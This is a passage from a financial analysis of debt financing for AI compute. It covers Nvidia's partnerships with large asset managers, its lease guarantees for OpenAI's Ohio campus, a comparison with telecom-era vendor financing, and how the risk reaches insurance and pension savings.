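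| BlackRock | Management fees | Probably little beyond stakes in its own funds | AI Infrastructure Partnership, Aligned Data Centers |
| Blackstone | Management and arranging fees | Probably little beyond stakes in its own funds | QTS, loans to CoreWeave |
| Brookfield | Management fees, profits from projects it owns | Its own share of those projects | AI infrastructure fund, planned campus in Kentucky |
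| Goldman Sachs | Underwriting and structuring fees, management fees | Debt it has committed to fund but not yet sold | Helped arrange CoreWeave's March loan |

**Apollo** has the clearest need for this debt. Its insurer, Athene, sells annuities and took in $22 billion in the second quarter. Apollo has to invest that money at a higher yield than Athene has promised its customers. Apollo's investment-grade loans that quarter paid about two percentage points more than corporate bonds with similar ratings. Large, highly rated compute loans that also pay more than such bonds would suit Athene.

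Roytburg explains that insurers and pension funds want assets that last for decades, to match what they owe. Loans against GPUs have mostly run for five or six years, so they meet these investors' need for yield but not for long-dated debt. A loan against a building with its own power supply, like Meta's Hyperion campus, meets both needs.

Apollo made $785 million from fees in the second quarter and $877 million from Athene's spread, so slightly more than half of these core earnings came from money it had at risk. The fees included a record $277 million from arranging and selling deals. Apollo will collect its fees on the $35 billion Broadcom financing as the borrower draws the money, mostly between late 2026 and the autumn of 2027. Many investors who buy part of a loan later become clients who pay management fees, according to Apollo's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Large compute loans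 also help Apollo compete with banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs for big corporate borrowers, a rivalry described in *Apollo Muscles In on Wall Street’s Turf With $300 Billion of Loans* (Benitez, 2026).

Holding the debt can pay much better than a fee. In December 2025, Apollo bought about $3.5 billion of xAI's debt, which had a 10% interest rate, at 99 cents on the dollar, according to Catenaa's *Apollo Nets $250Mn In Paper Profits From xAI Support* (2026). The price rose to as much as 106 cents after SpaceX agreed to merge with xAI, a paper gain of roughly $250 million. Some of that gain presumably belongs to Apollo's clients.

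**KKR** has a similar motive, because it owns the insurer Global Atlantic. In the August press release, its chief executives emphasised "long-duration capital", but they did not say how much compute debt Global Atlantic might hold. KKR also wants to own the sites. It launched Helix with Nvidia, the Kuwait Investment Authority and the power company Vistra, according to *NVIDIA Partners in $10B AI Infrastructure Platform*. Szlezak, a KKR executive, is also Helix's chief investment officer. Helix covers data centres, power generation and fibre, so customers who can borrow to buy chips might also use Helix.

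**BlackRock** mainly manages other people's money. Its AI Infrastructure Partnership, which includes Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, is seeking $30 billion of equity, or up to $100 billion including debt. The partnership led the purchase of Aligned Data Centers for roughly $40 billion, according to peinsights' *Apollo, Blackstone, Brookfield, and KKR line up behind NVIDIA*. Fink told CNBC that BlackRock already had some of the capital for Nvidia's customers but would need to raise "quite a bit more".

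Fink also argued that investors need this debt. He said many are "overinvested in equities", while Americans hold $9 trillion in money-market funds, which invest in very short-term debt. Compute debt, he argued, would give both groups a high-quality investment with a long-term return. A pension fund whose shares have risen for years may well hold more of them than it intended, and selling some to buy bonds would make its income more predictable. Marc Rowan, Apollo's chief executive, said on the August earnings call that ten companies make up nearly half the value of the S&P 500, so an index fund offers less diversification than it used to.

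But many of those companies' share prices depend on AI. If AI earns less than investors expect, compute debt could lose value at the same time as the shares it was meant to balance. Lenders would still normally do better than shareholders, because they have a contract and get paid first. So Fink is probably right that swapping AI shares for compute debt reduces risk, but debt from an unrelated industry would reduce it more. Moving from a money-market fund to compute debt clearly increases risk. Not all compute debt will be high quality, either, since two of CoreWeave's three GPU-backed loans in 2026 had ratings below investment grade.

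**Blackstone** is one of the largest private owners of data centres. It bought QTS for about $10 billion in 2021 and has since leased out many times more capacity, according to peinsights. As a landlord, it benefits when customers can finance the chips they put in its buildings. Gray told CNBC that demand for large language models at Blackstone's companies had risen sevenfold in six months, though that is weak evidence of how much they would pay.

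Gray expects private lenders to fund a project's first few years, when it has no income, and public markets to take over once the income is steady. He cited CoreWeave, saying its borrowing costs had fallen dramatically since it went public. CoreWeave's cheap March loan supports his claim, but that loan was backed by a contract with Meta, and the loan CoreWeave completed around the time Gray spoke cost far more.

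**Brookfield** intends to build and own compute as well as lend against it. Bruce Flatt, its chief executive, described a progression from power stations to data centres and now to the equipment inside them. Brookfield has raised the first part of an AI infrastructure fund and plans a $100 billion data centre campus in Kentucky. It also stands to gain from demand for electricity through Westinghouse, which designs nuclear reactors. An owner makes more than a lender if chips keep their value and loses money first if they don't, so Brookfield may be taking more risk per dollar than partners that only lend. Flatt told CNBC that Brookfield was "putting up $9 billion" for the project in South Korea, though the term sheet is not binding.

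**Goldman Sachs** offers access to buyers. It hopes to lead the public bond sales, a role that usually earns the largest share of the banks' fees. Its asset-management arm, which oversees more than $4 trillion, would also buy some of the debt for clients, according to Brush and colleagues. Goldman was talking to potential investors within days of the announcement, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Mobilizes Investors for Nvidia’s $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Push* (2026).

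A deal in November showed how these roles worked together. Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes to buy Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips for SpaceX, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026). Funds and affiliates of the two firms committed the financing, and Goldman structured it. Anchor investors included funds managed by BlackRock and by Goldman's asset-management arm, and accounts advised by KKR. The firms first proposed $40.2 billion and raised the amount because of strong demand. SpaceX's lease payments should begin in the first half of 2027, after the equipment arrives.

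The notes follow the same pattern as Nvidia's August platforms and involve four of the same six firms, but EconoTimes does not describe them as part of those platforms. If the partners count the notes towards the $500 billion, they have reached about 9% of it.

Goldman structured the debt in the SpaceX deal and bought some of it for clients. Apollo also coordinated the sale while its own funds invested. Large finance firms often take both roles, and they have procedures to manage the conflict of interest. Still, an arranger earns its fee when the deal closes, while buyers wait years to learn whether the deal was good. Apollo has a reason to care how the debt performs in those later years, at least for the debt that Athene keeps.

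None of the executives claimed that every deal would work. David Solomon, Goldman's chief executive, told CNBC that there would be "winners and losers" and that not all of the deals would earn ample returns. Gray said that lenders might demand higher rates if the amounts became very large. A firm that earns fees can tolerate some bad loans as long as clients keep investing, so its decision to join is weaker evidence that the asset is sound than a decision to hold the debt on its own books would be.

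### How far the infrastructure comparison holds

A toll road lasts for decades and often has no close competitor, and its owner typically has a government contract that sets how fast tolls can rise. Compute has none of these advantages. Any company with enough money, power and chips can build a competing data centre, so rents follow the market. New chips also do more work per unit of electricity, which makes older ones less competitive.

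The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner calls it a mistake to treat a rack of GPUs like a toll road. It points to how quickly GPUs age, how much power they use, and how few customers some projects depend on. It adds that a long contract is little help if the customer can easily terminate it.

Supporters can reply that lenders don't need a monopoly. Gray pointed out that American markets finance about $700 billion of cars a year. Cars lose value quickly and nobody regulates their resale price, but lenders still finance them because the loans are fairly short and there is plenty of data on defaults and used-car prices. Many power plants compete for customers, and they too rely on long contracts for steady income.

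Fast repayment protects lenders against chips that age quickly. Jim Zelter, Apollo's president, told shareholders in August that the firm looks for "amortizing structures that seek to eliminate residual value risk". If five years of rent repay the whole debt, lenders don't depend on what the chips are worth in the sixth year, though a default by the tenant in the third would still expose them to losses.

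This is a good defence of the loans, but it weakens part of the case for chips as an asset. A lender that expects the lease to repay everything is lending mostly to the tenant, with the chips as a backup. Gray's argument holds only if the chips matter much more than that, because otherwise the investor is still exposed mainly to the same few companies.

Prices so far suggest that the tenant or guarantor still matters most. The price of xAI's debt rose when SpaceX became involved, although the chips were the same, and the February deal that SpaceX guaranteed paid 7.375% instead of 10%. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the $35 billion Broadcom financing, which lowers the interest rate, according to Communications Today. Nvidia's offer to support its chips' residual value also implies that some lenders would not rely on that value alone.

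If a single company fails, moving its compute to a new tenant should be fairly easy because, unlike most other equipment, the machines can be used remotely and don't have to be shipped. It would be much harder if many tenants cut back at once. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) points out that these financings rest on the assumption that no lab will find a vastly more efficient way to build AI. Such a discovery could reduce the value of every cluster at once, and reassigning compute to other customers would then help little.

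Szlezak replies that lower costs increase demand. He told CNBC that the price of a token, the small piece of text that AI companies use to measure output, had fallen by 99% while adoption had grown even faster. That may well continue, but total demand can grow while an older chip earns less. Suppose an old chip brings in $100 a day and costs $25 to run. Software improvements raise its output by half, while competition from newer chips halves the price of a token. The chip's revenue falls to $75 a day, and the amount left for lenders and owners after running costs falls from $75 to $50. Software updates extend a chip's useful life, but many also improve the newer chips it competes with.

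The infrastructure comparison works better for the site, which can outlast several generations of chips if someone has set aside money to replace them. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner argues that the investable asset is the whole system: land with power, cooling, fibre, contracts and a capable operator. BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield and KKR already have investments in sites like these. But chips are the largest expense and age fastest, so much of the new borrowing would pay for equipment that is more like a fleet of leased vehicles than a toll road. Lenders can finance chips safely enough, but over a shorter period and with more attention to who is renting them.

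### Which marks of an asset class exist

Investors can already get credit ratings for compute debt. Moody's, Fitch and DBRS have rated CoreWeave's loans, and KBRA published two papers in 2026 on how to assess such debt, one about the risk of re-leasing the chips. The agencies' methods are still largely untested.

Lenders also have a good deal of price information. Nvidia can quote a median rent for the H100 across providers, so lenders can see what a chip earns today. They have more difficulty finding out what a large five-year-old cluster would sell for, because few have been sold. Compute does not yet seem to have a widely accepted equivalent of the appraisals that aircraft lenders use.

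Repeat issuance is the most convincing sign that compute is an investable asset class. Constellation Research's *Are Nvidia AI factories 'an investable asset class'?* likened the August announcement to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, which it described as big sums with no follow-through. The SpaceX notes have since shown that lenders will provide very large sums against Nvidia's chips, even if the platforms never get beyond memorandums. Seven large financings for AI chips announced in 2026 total about $100 billion. The list is incomplete, but it shows who has to pay.

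| Main customers behind the debt | Debt | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and xAI (three deals) | $51.0bn | 51% |
| Anthropic, with Broadcom's backing | $35.0bn | 35% |
| Meta, through CoreWeave | $8.5bn | 8% |
| CoreWeave's other customers (two deals) | $5.7bn | 6% |

Anthropic is the first customer for the Broadcom financing, according to Apollo (2026), so two companies account for about 86% of the debt. Lenders are relying on very few customers so far, though Huang may be right about the range of possible ones.

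Fink compared compute finance to the mortgage-backed securities market of the 1970s, when he began working in it. A mortgage security typically pools hundreds or thousands of similar loans, so investors can estimate what fraction will default. A compute deal may have a single tenant, so investors have to judge that tenant much as they would when buying its bonds. The comparison does fit with respect to credit support, since many early mortgage securities carried a guarantee from a US government agency and many early compute deals have relied on support from a large company.

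Private debt is also becoming easier to trade. In July, Apollo began publishing daily estimated values for its investment-grade credit products, and it says it has traded more than $30 billion of private assets. This covers all kinds of debt, not just compute. Apollo often arranges the loan, estimates its value and makes the market in it, so investors would have more reason to trust the prices if several competing firms quoted them.

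Compute deals mostly lack standard terms. Contracts, guarantees and repayment schedules vary, so an investor has to study each deal separately. Nvidia's platforms could help most by standardizing them. Flatt said the aim was to repeat the Korean project's structure around the world. If the six firms used similar leases, equipment designs and rights for lenders, investors could compare deals, and rating agencies could collect results across them.

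Lenders also lack a record of losses, which the platforms cannot supply in advance. They will know much more once a large tenant defaults and they have to replace it, because they will then see how long the chips sat idle and what rent the new tenant agreed to pay.

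## The case that this is Nvidia lending to its own customers by another route

In the cheapest compute loans so far, lenders have relied on the credit of a strong company such as Meta or SpaceX. Increasingly, they rely on Nvidia's credit when lending to its customers, which could not borrow on such terms alone. Critics therefore see the August plan as a form of vendor financing, in which a seller lends to its customers, or guarantees their debts, so that they can buy its products. They also complain that AI finance has become circular: Nvidia puts money or credit into a company, the company spends it on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the sale as revenue.

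Vendor financing is common and often harmless. Carmakers have lent to car buyers for about a century. The seller knows the product well and can often resell it after a default for more than a bank could. But a seller who wants to keep sales growing may lend to weaker and weaker customers. When those customers fail, the seller loses money on the old deals just as new orders fall.

### A price cut that does not show up in the price

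Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, calls Nvidia's residual-value support "in a certain sense, a price cut". Roytburg reports Thompson's argument that Nvidia is using its own profits to lower its customers' cost of capital and make data centres built on its chips easier to finance. Felix Wang of Hedgeye made nearly the same point in August and added that future demand would depend more on credit conditions.

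Nvidia has good reasons to prefer credit support to an ordinary discount. If it cut its prices, hyperscalers with excellent credit would want the lower price too. Credit support goes only to the customers who need it, and it costs Nvidia nothing unless Nvidia has to pay out.

The arrangement is very favourable to Nvidia because its gross margin is about 75%. Suppose an SPV buys $10 billion of Nvidia's systems, which cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make, and the SPV's lenders and owners pay the full price on delivery. If Nvidia has promised support worth 25% of that price and later has to pay all of it, it loses $2.5 billion and still keeps $5 billion of gross profit. A 25% discount would also have left Nvidia with $5 billion, but Nvidia would have been certain to give up the $2.5 billion.

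Nvidia can make a large profit on a deal even if the lenders lose money. A wave of defaults would hurt its later sales, so it doesn't necessarily want such deals. But on any single project, it has less reason than a lender to turn away a customer who might default.

Wang's point about credit conditions is harder to quantify, but Nvidia has published enough to attempt it. The company expects about $600 billion of revenue from roughly 16 gigawatts of compute for OpenAI, according to *英伟达掷15亿美元入股SB Energy ，锁定8GW AI算力，OpenAI将成为唯一租户*, 李's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That is $37.5 billion per gigawatt, or about two thirds of the $50–60 billion that Jensen Huang says a one-gigawatt data centre costs. If Nvidia received the same share of the $500 billion, its sales through the platforms would be about $330 billion.

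Those sales would equal about 15% of Nvidia's current annual data centre revenue if spread over five years, and about 38% if spread over two. That revenue was running at $430 billion a year in the quarter Nvidia reported in November. Nvidia would make some of these sales without the platforms, so a credit freeze would cost it less than these percentages imply. But losing even 15% would be serious because Nvidia has already ordered the parts. It has $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments, of which $267 billion falls due by January 2029, although it can cancel or reschedule some of them.

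In September 2025, before these partnerships, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Stacy Rasgon, who covers Nvidia for the research firm Bernstein, said the money would help OpenAI reach its very ambitious compute targets and help Nvidia make sure the data centres got built, but would also fuel existing worries about circularity.

### The reply that the money comes from outside

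Nvidia's supporters reply that outside investors would supply most of the money and judge each project for themselves, while Nvidia's support is optional and capped at 25%. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley thought this eased the concern about circular financing.

Moore is right about circularity in the narrow sense. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI lab and the lab spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue but has no more cash than before. If pension funds and insurers lend the lab the $10 billion instead, Nvidia gains $10 billion in cash. Even if it later pays the maximum support, it keeps three quarters of that money.

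The claim that lenders will judge each deal independently is less certain. If Nvidia protects a lender against the first part of a fall in chip prices, the lender has less reason to investigate those prices. Nvidia may also help fund the purchase of its own chips. It was an anchor investor in the Valor fund that buys GPUs for xAI, so some of the equity that protects Apollo's loan came from Nvidia. Neither firm has published how much.

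We could test the lenders' independence by comparing interest rates on loans that have Nvidia's support with rates on similar loans that lack it, though there are no such loans to compare yet. Nearly equal rates would suggest that lenders were relying on their own view of the project. If unsupported loans had far higher rates, or nobody would make them, much of the demand would depend on Nvidia's credit.

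The 25% limit also applies only to the platforms. Nvidia already supports its customers in several other ways, and those commitments are much larger than what it has so far promised through the six firms.

### What Nvidia has already promised

Nvidia lends to customers directly in one modest way. It normally expects payment shortly after delivery, but it gives some customers with investment-grade ratings between 90 days and a year to pay. For customers with weaker credit, it mostly makes promises to third parties. The table shows the ceilings Nvidia disclosed in its August filing, including those for the Ohio guarantees, which it signed in August, shortly after the quarter ended.

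| Commitment | Maximum | When Nvidia would have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for OpenAI's leases in Ohio | $105.0bn | OpenAI defaults |
| Guarantees for AI clouds' data centre leases | $3.5bn | The AI cloud defaults |
| Agreements to buy capacity from AI clouds | $36bn | The AI cloud does not sell the capacity to anyone else |
| Data centre leases meant for other companies | $20bn | Nvidia has not yet passed the lease on |
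| Total | $164.5bn | |

These are maximums, and Nvidia would be very unlikely to pay all of them. Some of the payments would also buy it things such as computing capacity. Nvidia made a profit of $118 billion in the first half of its financial year, and at that rate the total equals about eight months of profit. If Nvidia also gave the maximum support to all $500 billion of projects on the new platforms, the total would rise to about $290 billion.

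The $3.5 billion of guarantees for AI clouds is the simplest item. An AI cloud rents a building with power, and Nvidia promises the landlord to cover the lease if the cloud defaults. The exposure shrinks over five to seven years as the tenants pay their rent, and they have put $712 million in escrow to protect Nvidia. Nvidia estimated that the market value of these guarantees was insignificant, so it evidently expects to pay very little.

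In the three months to July, Nvidia introduced the agreements to buy capacity. An AI cloud buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia commits to rent computing time on them, typically for six years. If the AI cloud finds a customer willing to pay more, it can sell the capacity to that customer instead. Nvidia's commitment then falls, and Nvidia may receive a share of the revenue. If the AI cloud finds no such customer, Nvidia has to take the capacity.

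This comes closest to what critics mean by circular financing, because Nvidia is promising to buy from its own customer. The AI cloud gets a minimum income that it can presumably show to lenders, and Nvidia sells chips now but may have to make payments until the early 2030s. If demand stays strong, Nvidia will pay little and may earn extra. If demand weakens, it will be paying for computers it does not need while its chip sales are falling. Nvidia warned shareholders that it might be unable to use or resell all of the capacity.

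Nvidia has signed $20 billion of leases, each for about 15 years, on data centres that should open between early 2027 and early 2029. It expects to reassign them to other companies. The leases let it reserve sites with power, which are scarce, before it knows exactly who will use them. Nvidia is the tenant on each lease until another company takes it over.

The table leaves out a further $29 billion that Nvidia has committed to renting cloud capacity for its own research. Some of that money goes to companies that buy its chips, but Nvidia would need the capacity anyway to develop AI models and software for self-driving cars.

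### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

At the end of July, Nvidia held $99 billion of shares and similar investments in other companies, nearly a third of its total assets. It had committed to invest another $25 billion, some of it in AI model makers and infrastructure financiers. In six months it spent $42.4 billion on such investments, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier.

The $42.4 billion equaled 24% of Nvidia's revenue over the same six months, which puts a rough upper limit on how much of that revenue could be circular in the narrow sense. The true share must be well below that, because Nvidia also invests in companies that don't buy its chips, and the companies that do buy them also spend money on many other things. Still, the same calculation a year earlier would have given just over 1%.

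Gains on Nvidia's shareholdings, mostly unrealised, added $23.7 billion to its pre-tax profit in the half-year, about a sixth of the total. AI companies' valuations depend partly on how much compute they can get, so Nvidia may raise the value of its stakes in them by helping them finance that compute. In a slump, those stakes would lose value just as Nvidia became more likely to have to pay out on its guarantees.

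### The Ohio guarantee

Nearly two thirds of the $164.5 billion relates to a single campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and operate it, and OpenAI has signed 20-year leases. Nvidia has guaranteed part of what OpenAI owes on the first 4.25 gigawatts. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Nvidia therefore supplies the chips, guarantees some of the tenant's obligations and owns part of the landlord.

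The press generally described the final deal as a retreat. In July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion backstop for a 10-gigawatt campus, plus $350 billion of chip financing. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) put the reduced backstop at less than $120 billion, and the contract caps it at $105 billion.

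But most of the reduction came from guaranteeing less of the campus. The July plan worked out at $25 billion per gigawatt and the final deal at $24.7 billion. The comparison isn't exact, because the final deal's 4.25 gigawatts includes only the computing equipment's power, while the July plan's 10 gigawatts may have included cooling and other uses. If the July plan covered the same eight gigawatts of computing load the campus could eventually have, the guarantee fell from about $31 billion to $25 billion per gigawatt, and the smaller scope still explains about four fifths of the cut. Nvidia also has an option to support roughly 3.8 gigawatts more, which at the same rate would add about $94 billion and bring the total close to $200 billion.

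#### What kind of guarantee it is

Dina (2026) argued in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that Nvidia had guaranteed the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent. Dina compared the deal to a car lease in which a third party promises that the car will still be worth a set amount. Dina's reading was natural because the contract, which Nvidia attached to its August filing, is titled "Residual Value Guaranty".

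The contract's terms mostly count against this view. Nvidia does not have to pay if the campus loses value while OpenAI keeps paying its rent. The guarantee takes effect only if OpenAI's tenant company becomes insolvent, or misses payments and fails to make them up in time. The landlord must also have the right to end the lease and intend to do so.

Nvidia's guarantee ends if OpenAI leaves in a way the lease allows. Meta's guarantee for the Hyperion campus applies when Meta leaves, which makes it a true residual-value guarantee. Nvidia's is closer to a lease guarantee, and Nvidia describes it as credit support for "defined portions of lease and power payments".

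The value of the property matters after a default, when the parties work out how much Nvidia owes. Nvidia can then take over the lease or name another company to do so, have the landlord look for a new tenant or a buyer, or let the lease end. It can also put off the decision for up to a year if it makes certain payments. The contract lists these as options for Nvidia to choose from, though Nvidia blacked out the detailed terms of each. Dina instead describes a fixed order in which SB Energy first tries to find a new tenant and then tries to sell.

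Nvidia also blacked out the formula for its payment, but the contract refers to a guaranteed minimum value, which suggests roughly how the payment works. Suppose that minimum is $10 billion for one of the campus's nine data centres. If OpenAI defaulted and the landlord could sell the building for only $7 billion, Nvidia would owe about $3 billion. If the building lost the same value but OpenAI kept paying, Nvidia would owe nothing. The guarantee therefore protects the landlord and its lenders against OpenAI's default, and property prices affect how much Nvidia owes if that happens.

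Dina's distinction matters less because the two risks are linked. OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI in general has fallen short of expectations, and few other companies would then want 4.25 gigawatts in southern Ohio. Nvidia would probably face its largest payments when the buildings were hardest to fill. If OpenAI failed because of its own mistakes, a building with several gigawatts of power should be easy to let.

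#### How Nvidia has limited the risk

Nvidia does not have to cover a loss on a data centre until the centre is ready for use, so it avoids most of the risk that construction will go wrong. Each guarantee generally starts when the lease does, and the first should start in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which runs from early 2028 to early 2029. The exposure then grows as SB Energy completes each of the nine phases, and shrinks over each 20-year lease as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia has not published the schedule for this decline, but if it were even, about half of the original exposure on each lease would remain after ten years.

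Other money would go towards the landlord's losses before or alongside Nvidia's. The landlord must use OpenAI's security deposit and any reserves before asking Nvidia to pay certain costs. It must also pursue OpenAI's parent company, another guarantor of the lease. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, which Dina considers important to the deal. This promise would help if OpenAI missed payments during a temporary cash shortage, but it would be worth much less if OpenAI were insolvent. Nvidia has warned shareholders that it may not recover the money promptly or in full.

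The guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a high enough credit rating (Nvidia has not disclosed the threshold) or provides a letter of credit or similar promise from a highly rated institution. These terms should please Nvidia's shareholders if OpenAI prospers, but the guarantee will last longest if OpenAI's credit stays weak.

#### What Nvidia gets in return

The campus must use Nvidia's systems for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. 李 reports that Nvidia told investors each generation of equipment there would include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150–200 billion of revenue. At a 75% gross margin, one generation would give Nvidia $113–150 billion in gross profit, more than its maximum loss on the guarantee. OpenAI would probably replace the chips several times over the 20 years.

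This makes the guarantee look like a good deal for Nvidia, as long as someone pays for the first generation of chips. The guarantee doesn't cover the chips, which OpenAI still has to finance. The worst case for Nvidia is an early default, after SB Energy has finished the buildings but before OpenAI has filled them with equipment. Nvidia could then owe tens of billions of dollars after selling relatively little of it.

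Exclusivity could also make a default more expensive. Some of the companies best able to take over a site this large, such as Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips and would probably offer less for a campus they had to fill with Nvidia's. Nvidia could waive the condition to attract a tenant, but it would then be helping a competitor.

Nvidia argues that land, power and buildings are inputs like memory chips, which it should secure early when it can see demand coming. That is a reasonable commercial strategy, but it is also vendor financing by any ordinary definition, because Nvidia is using its own credit so that a customer can house more of Nvidia's products.

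### What had changed by October

By 25 October, the ceiling on Nvidia's guarantees had risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Because the OpenAI portion was still capped at $105 billion, guarantees for other partners had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in one quarter. EconoTimes had earlier reported that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars of credit support for a data centre that the AI cloud Nscale is planning for Anthropic, which may explain part of the increase.

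As in Ohio, the support takes effect gradually as developers complete the projects. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by that date, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the largest guarantees cannot cost Nvidia anything until the Ohio leases begin.

Nvidia can easily afford its guarantees at present. They total $118 billion, which is less than six months of profit at the $65.3 billion it earned in the October quarter. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter through dividends and share purchases, which it could stop if it needed the money. The growth of the smaller guarantees is more of a concern than the total. Nvidia said in August that it would focus on exceptional sites, but outsiders will find that harder to check as the number of projects increases.

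### The telecom precedent

Critics often compare Nvidia with the companies that made telephone and internet equipment around 2000. A 1996 US law had opened local telephone markets to competition, and dozens of new carriers, many with little revenue, borrowed heavily to build networks. Lucent and Nortel, the two largest North American equipment makers, competed for the carriers' orders partly by offering to finance the purchases.

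Lucent's annual reports show that by September 2000 it had committed about $8.1 billion to customers in loans and guarantees, although customers had drawn only part of it. Over the next two financial years, as many of them failed, Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer financing. That sum equals 43% of the commitments, but it includes some ordinary unpaid bills. Nortel had committed about $3.1 billion, of which customers owed it roughly $1.4 billion.

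The loss of sales did far more damage. Lucent's annual revenue fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to $12 billion in 2002, and Nortel's fell from about $30 billion to $11 billion. Most of the carriers' money came from banks and bond investors, and when those lenders stopped lending, the carriers stopped buying. This supports Wang's point that a seller whose customers buy on credit depends on the credit market, whoever does the lending.

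Lucent's dealings with one carrier, Winstar, show how financing can distort sales. In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's network. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and its trustee sued. The court found that Lucent had used its power as a lender to make Winstar buy equipment before it was needed, and some that was never needed, to increase Lucent's reported revenue. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return about $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before the bankruptcy.

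There is no evidence that Nvidia has done anything similar. Its customers have generally complained of getting too few chips, and Nvidia still reported supply constraints in August. The platforms would also make such conduct harder, because an outside lender would have to agree to pay for the unneeded equipment.

The two companies' commitments look very different depending on what we compare them with.

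| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum support for customers | $8.1bn | $164.5bn |
| As a share of annual revenue | 28% | 46% |
| Compared with annual profit | Almost seven years | About eight months |

The figures for Nvidia double its results for the six months to July to approximate a full year. They also include leases and purchase commitments, which Lucent's figure does not, so the revenue comparison is somewhat unfair to Nvidia. If only the guarantees were counted, Nvidia's share would be about 31%, close to Lucent's. So Nvidia supports its customers at least as heavily as Lucent did, relative to its sales.

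Nvidia's profit is the main reason to expect a different outcome. Lucent earned about $1.2 billion in 2000, so it could not absorb billions of dollars of bad loans. If Nvidia lost a similar proportion of its commitments, it would lose about $70 billion, which is less than four months of its current profit. This comparison slightly overstates Nvidia's safety, because profits disappear in a slump. Lucent went from a profit to a loss of about $16 billion in one year. But Nvidia starts from a far stronger position, and its largest guarantees would fall due over many years.

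Nvidia's orders from suppliers may be a better parallel to the telecom boom than its guarantees. Cisco, another equipment maker, ordered large quantities of parts during the boom because it feared shortages. When demand collapsed in 2001, it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Nvidia's supply commitments are considerably larger than all its support for customers, and it made most of them in a single quarter.

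Nvidia's plan also resembles the telecom boom in its use of outside money, the feature its supporters find most reassuring. Bond investors and banks supplied far more of the telecom industry's debt than Lucent and Nortel did. WorldCom, a carrier that went bankrupt in 2002, owed around $40 billion, several times what Lucent had promised to all its customers. The telecom lenders made their own decisions, as Nvidia's partners say they will, and many still lost most of their money.

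## The case that the risk passes to insurance and retirement savings

A third group of commentators worries that losses from AI lending will fall on people's retirement savings, as some losses did in the telecom bust. New York State's public pension fund led the investors who sued over WorldCom's collapse. The commentators say that companies and shareholders who could afford losses funded the first years of the AI boom, while the new platforms would draw on savings that people expect to be safe.

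Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business* that the risk of AI infrastructure is passing to insurance and retirement savings. The big technology companies first spent their spare cash, then borrowed. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised $108 billion of debt in 2025 and another $194 billion by 7 July 2026. By then investors were placing orders for less than twice the amount of bonds on offer, down from five times in February. In June, Google announced it would raise $85 billion by selling shares. Thompson sees Nvidia's platforms as a further step because they would bring in "safety-seeking assets", meaning the reserves of insurers and pension funds.

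Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, describes the same path starting with the saver. As Roytburg summarises it, the finance industry puts more private investments into ordinary people's retirement accounts, raises enormous private-credit and infrastructure funds, and uses the money to build data centres for AI companies to rent.

Thompson's distinction needs some care, because retirement money has been in the AI boom from the start: anyone whose pension is in a US index fund already owns Nvidia and Microsoft. But shareholders expect the value of their shares to swing, while annuity buyers are promised a fixed sum. Thompson also points out that the new risk is "unmarked, unlike equity". A fall in Nvidia's share price shows up in a retirement account the same day, whereas a private loan can lose value for months before anyone records it.

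### From savings to compute debt

An annuity is a contract in which a customer pays an insurer now for a guaranteed return or income later. Americans bought a record $461.3 billion of annuities in 2025, nearly double the figure five years earlier, according to Araullo's *Record annuity sales mask growing capital concerns for US life insurers* (2026).

Suppose a retiree pays $100,000 for an annuity that guarantees 5% a year for five years. The insurer gives the money to an asset manager, which may own the insurer. The manager puts $5,000 into 7% notes from an SPV and the rest into other bonds and mortgages. The SPV buys GPUs and leases them to an AI lab, whose rent pays the interest on the notes. The insurer earns two percentage points more on that $5,000 than it owes the retiree, before costs.

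If the notes then lose a fifth of their value, the insurer's owners bear the $1,000 loss, and the insurer still owes the retiree the full amount. The retiree is at risk only if losses across the whole portfolio use up the insurer's capital, and even then state guaranty funds cover claims up to a limit.

Pension money can take a similar path. A pension fund typically promises a sum to a private-credit fund, which calls for the cash as it finds loans to make and may keep it for years. The pension fund can also buy an SPV's public bonds directly. Ordinary bond funds can buy them too, so workers may own some of this debt through their retirement accounts without having chosen it.

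| Where the savings start | How they reach an SPV | Who bears a loss first |
|---|---|---|
| Annuity | The insurer buys notes, directly or through a fund | The insurer's owners |
| Traditional pension | The pension fund buys bonds or joins a private-credit fund | The employer, or taxpayers for a public pension |
| 401(k) or similar account | A bond fund, or a mixed fund that includes private assets | The saver |
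| Private-credit fund sold to individuals | The fund buys notes or makes loans | The investor |
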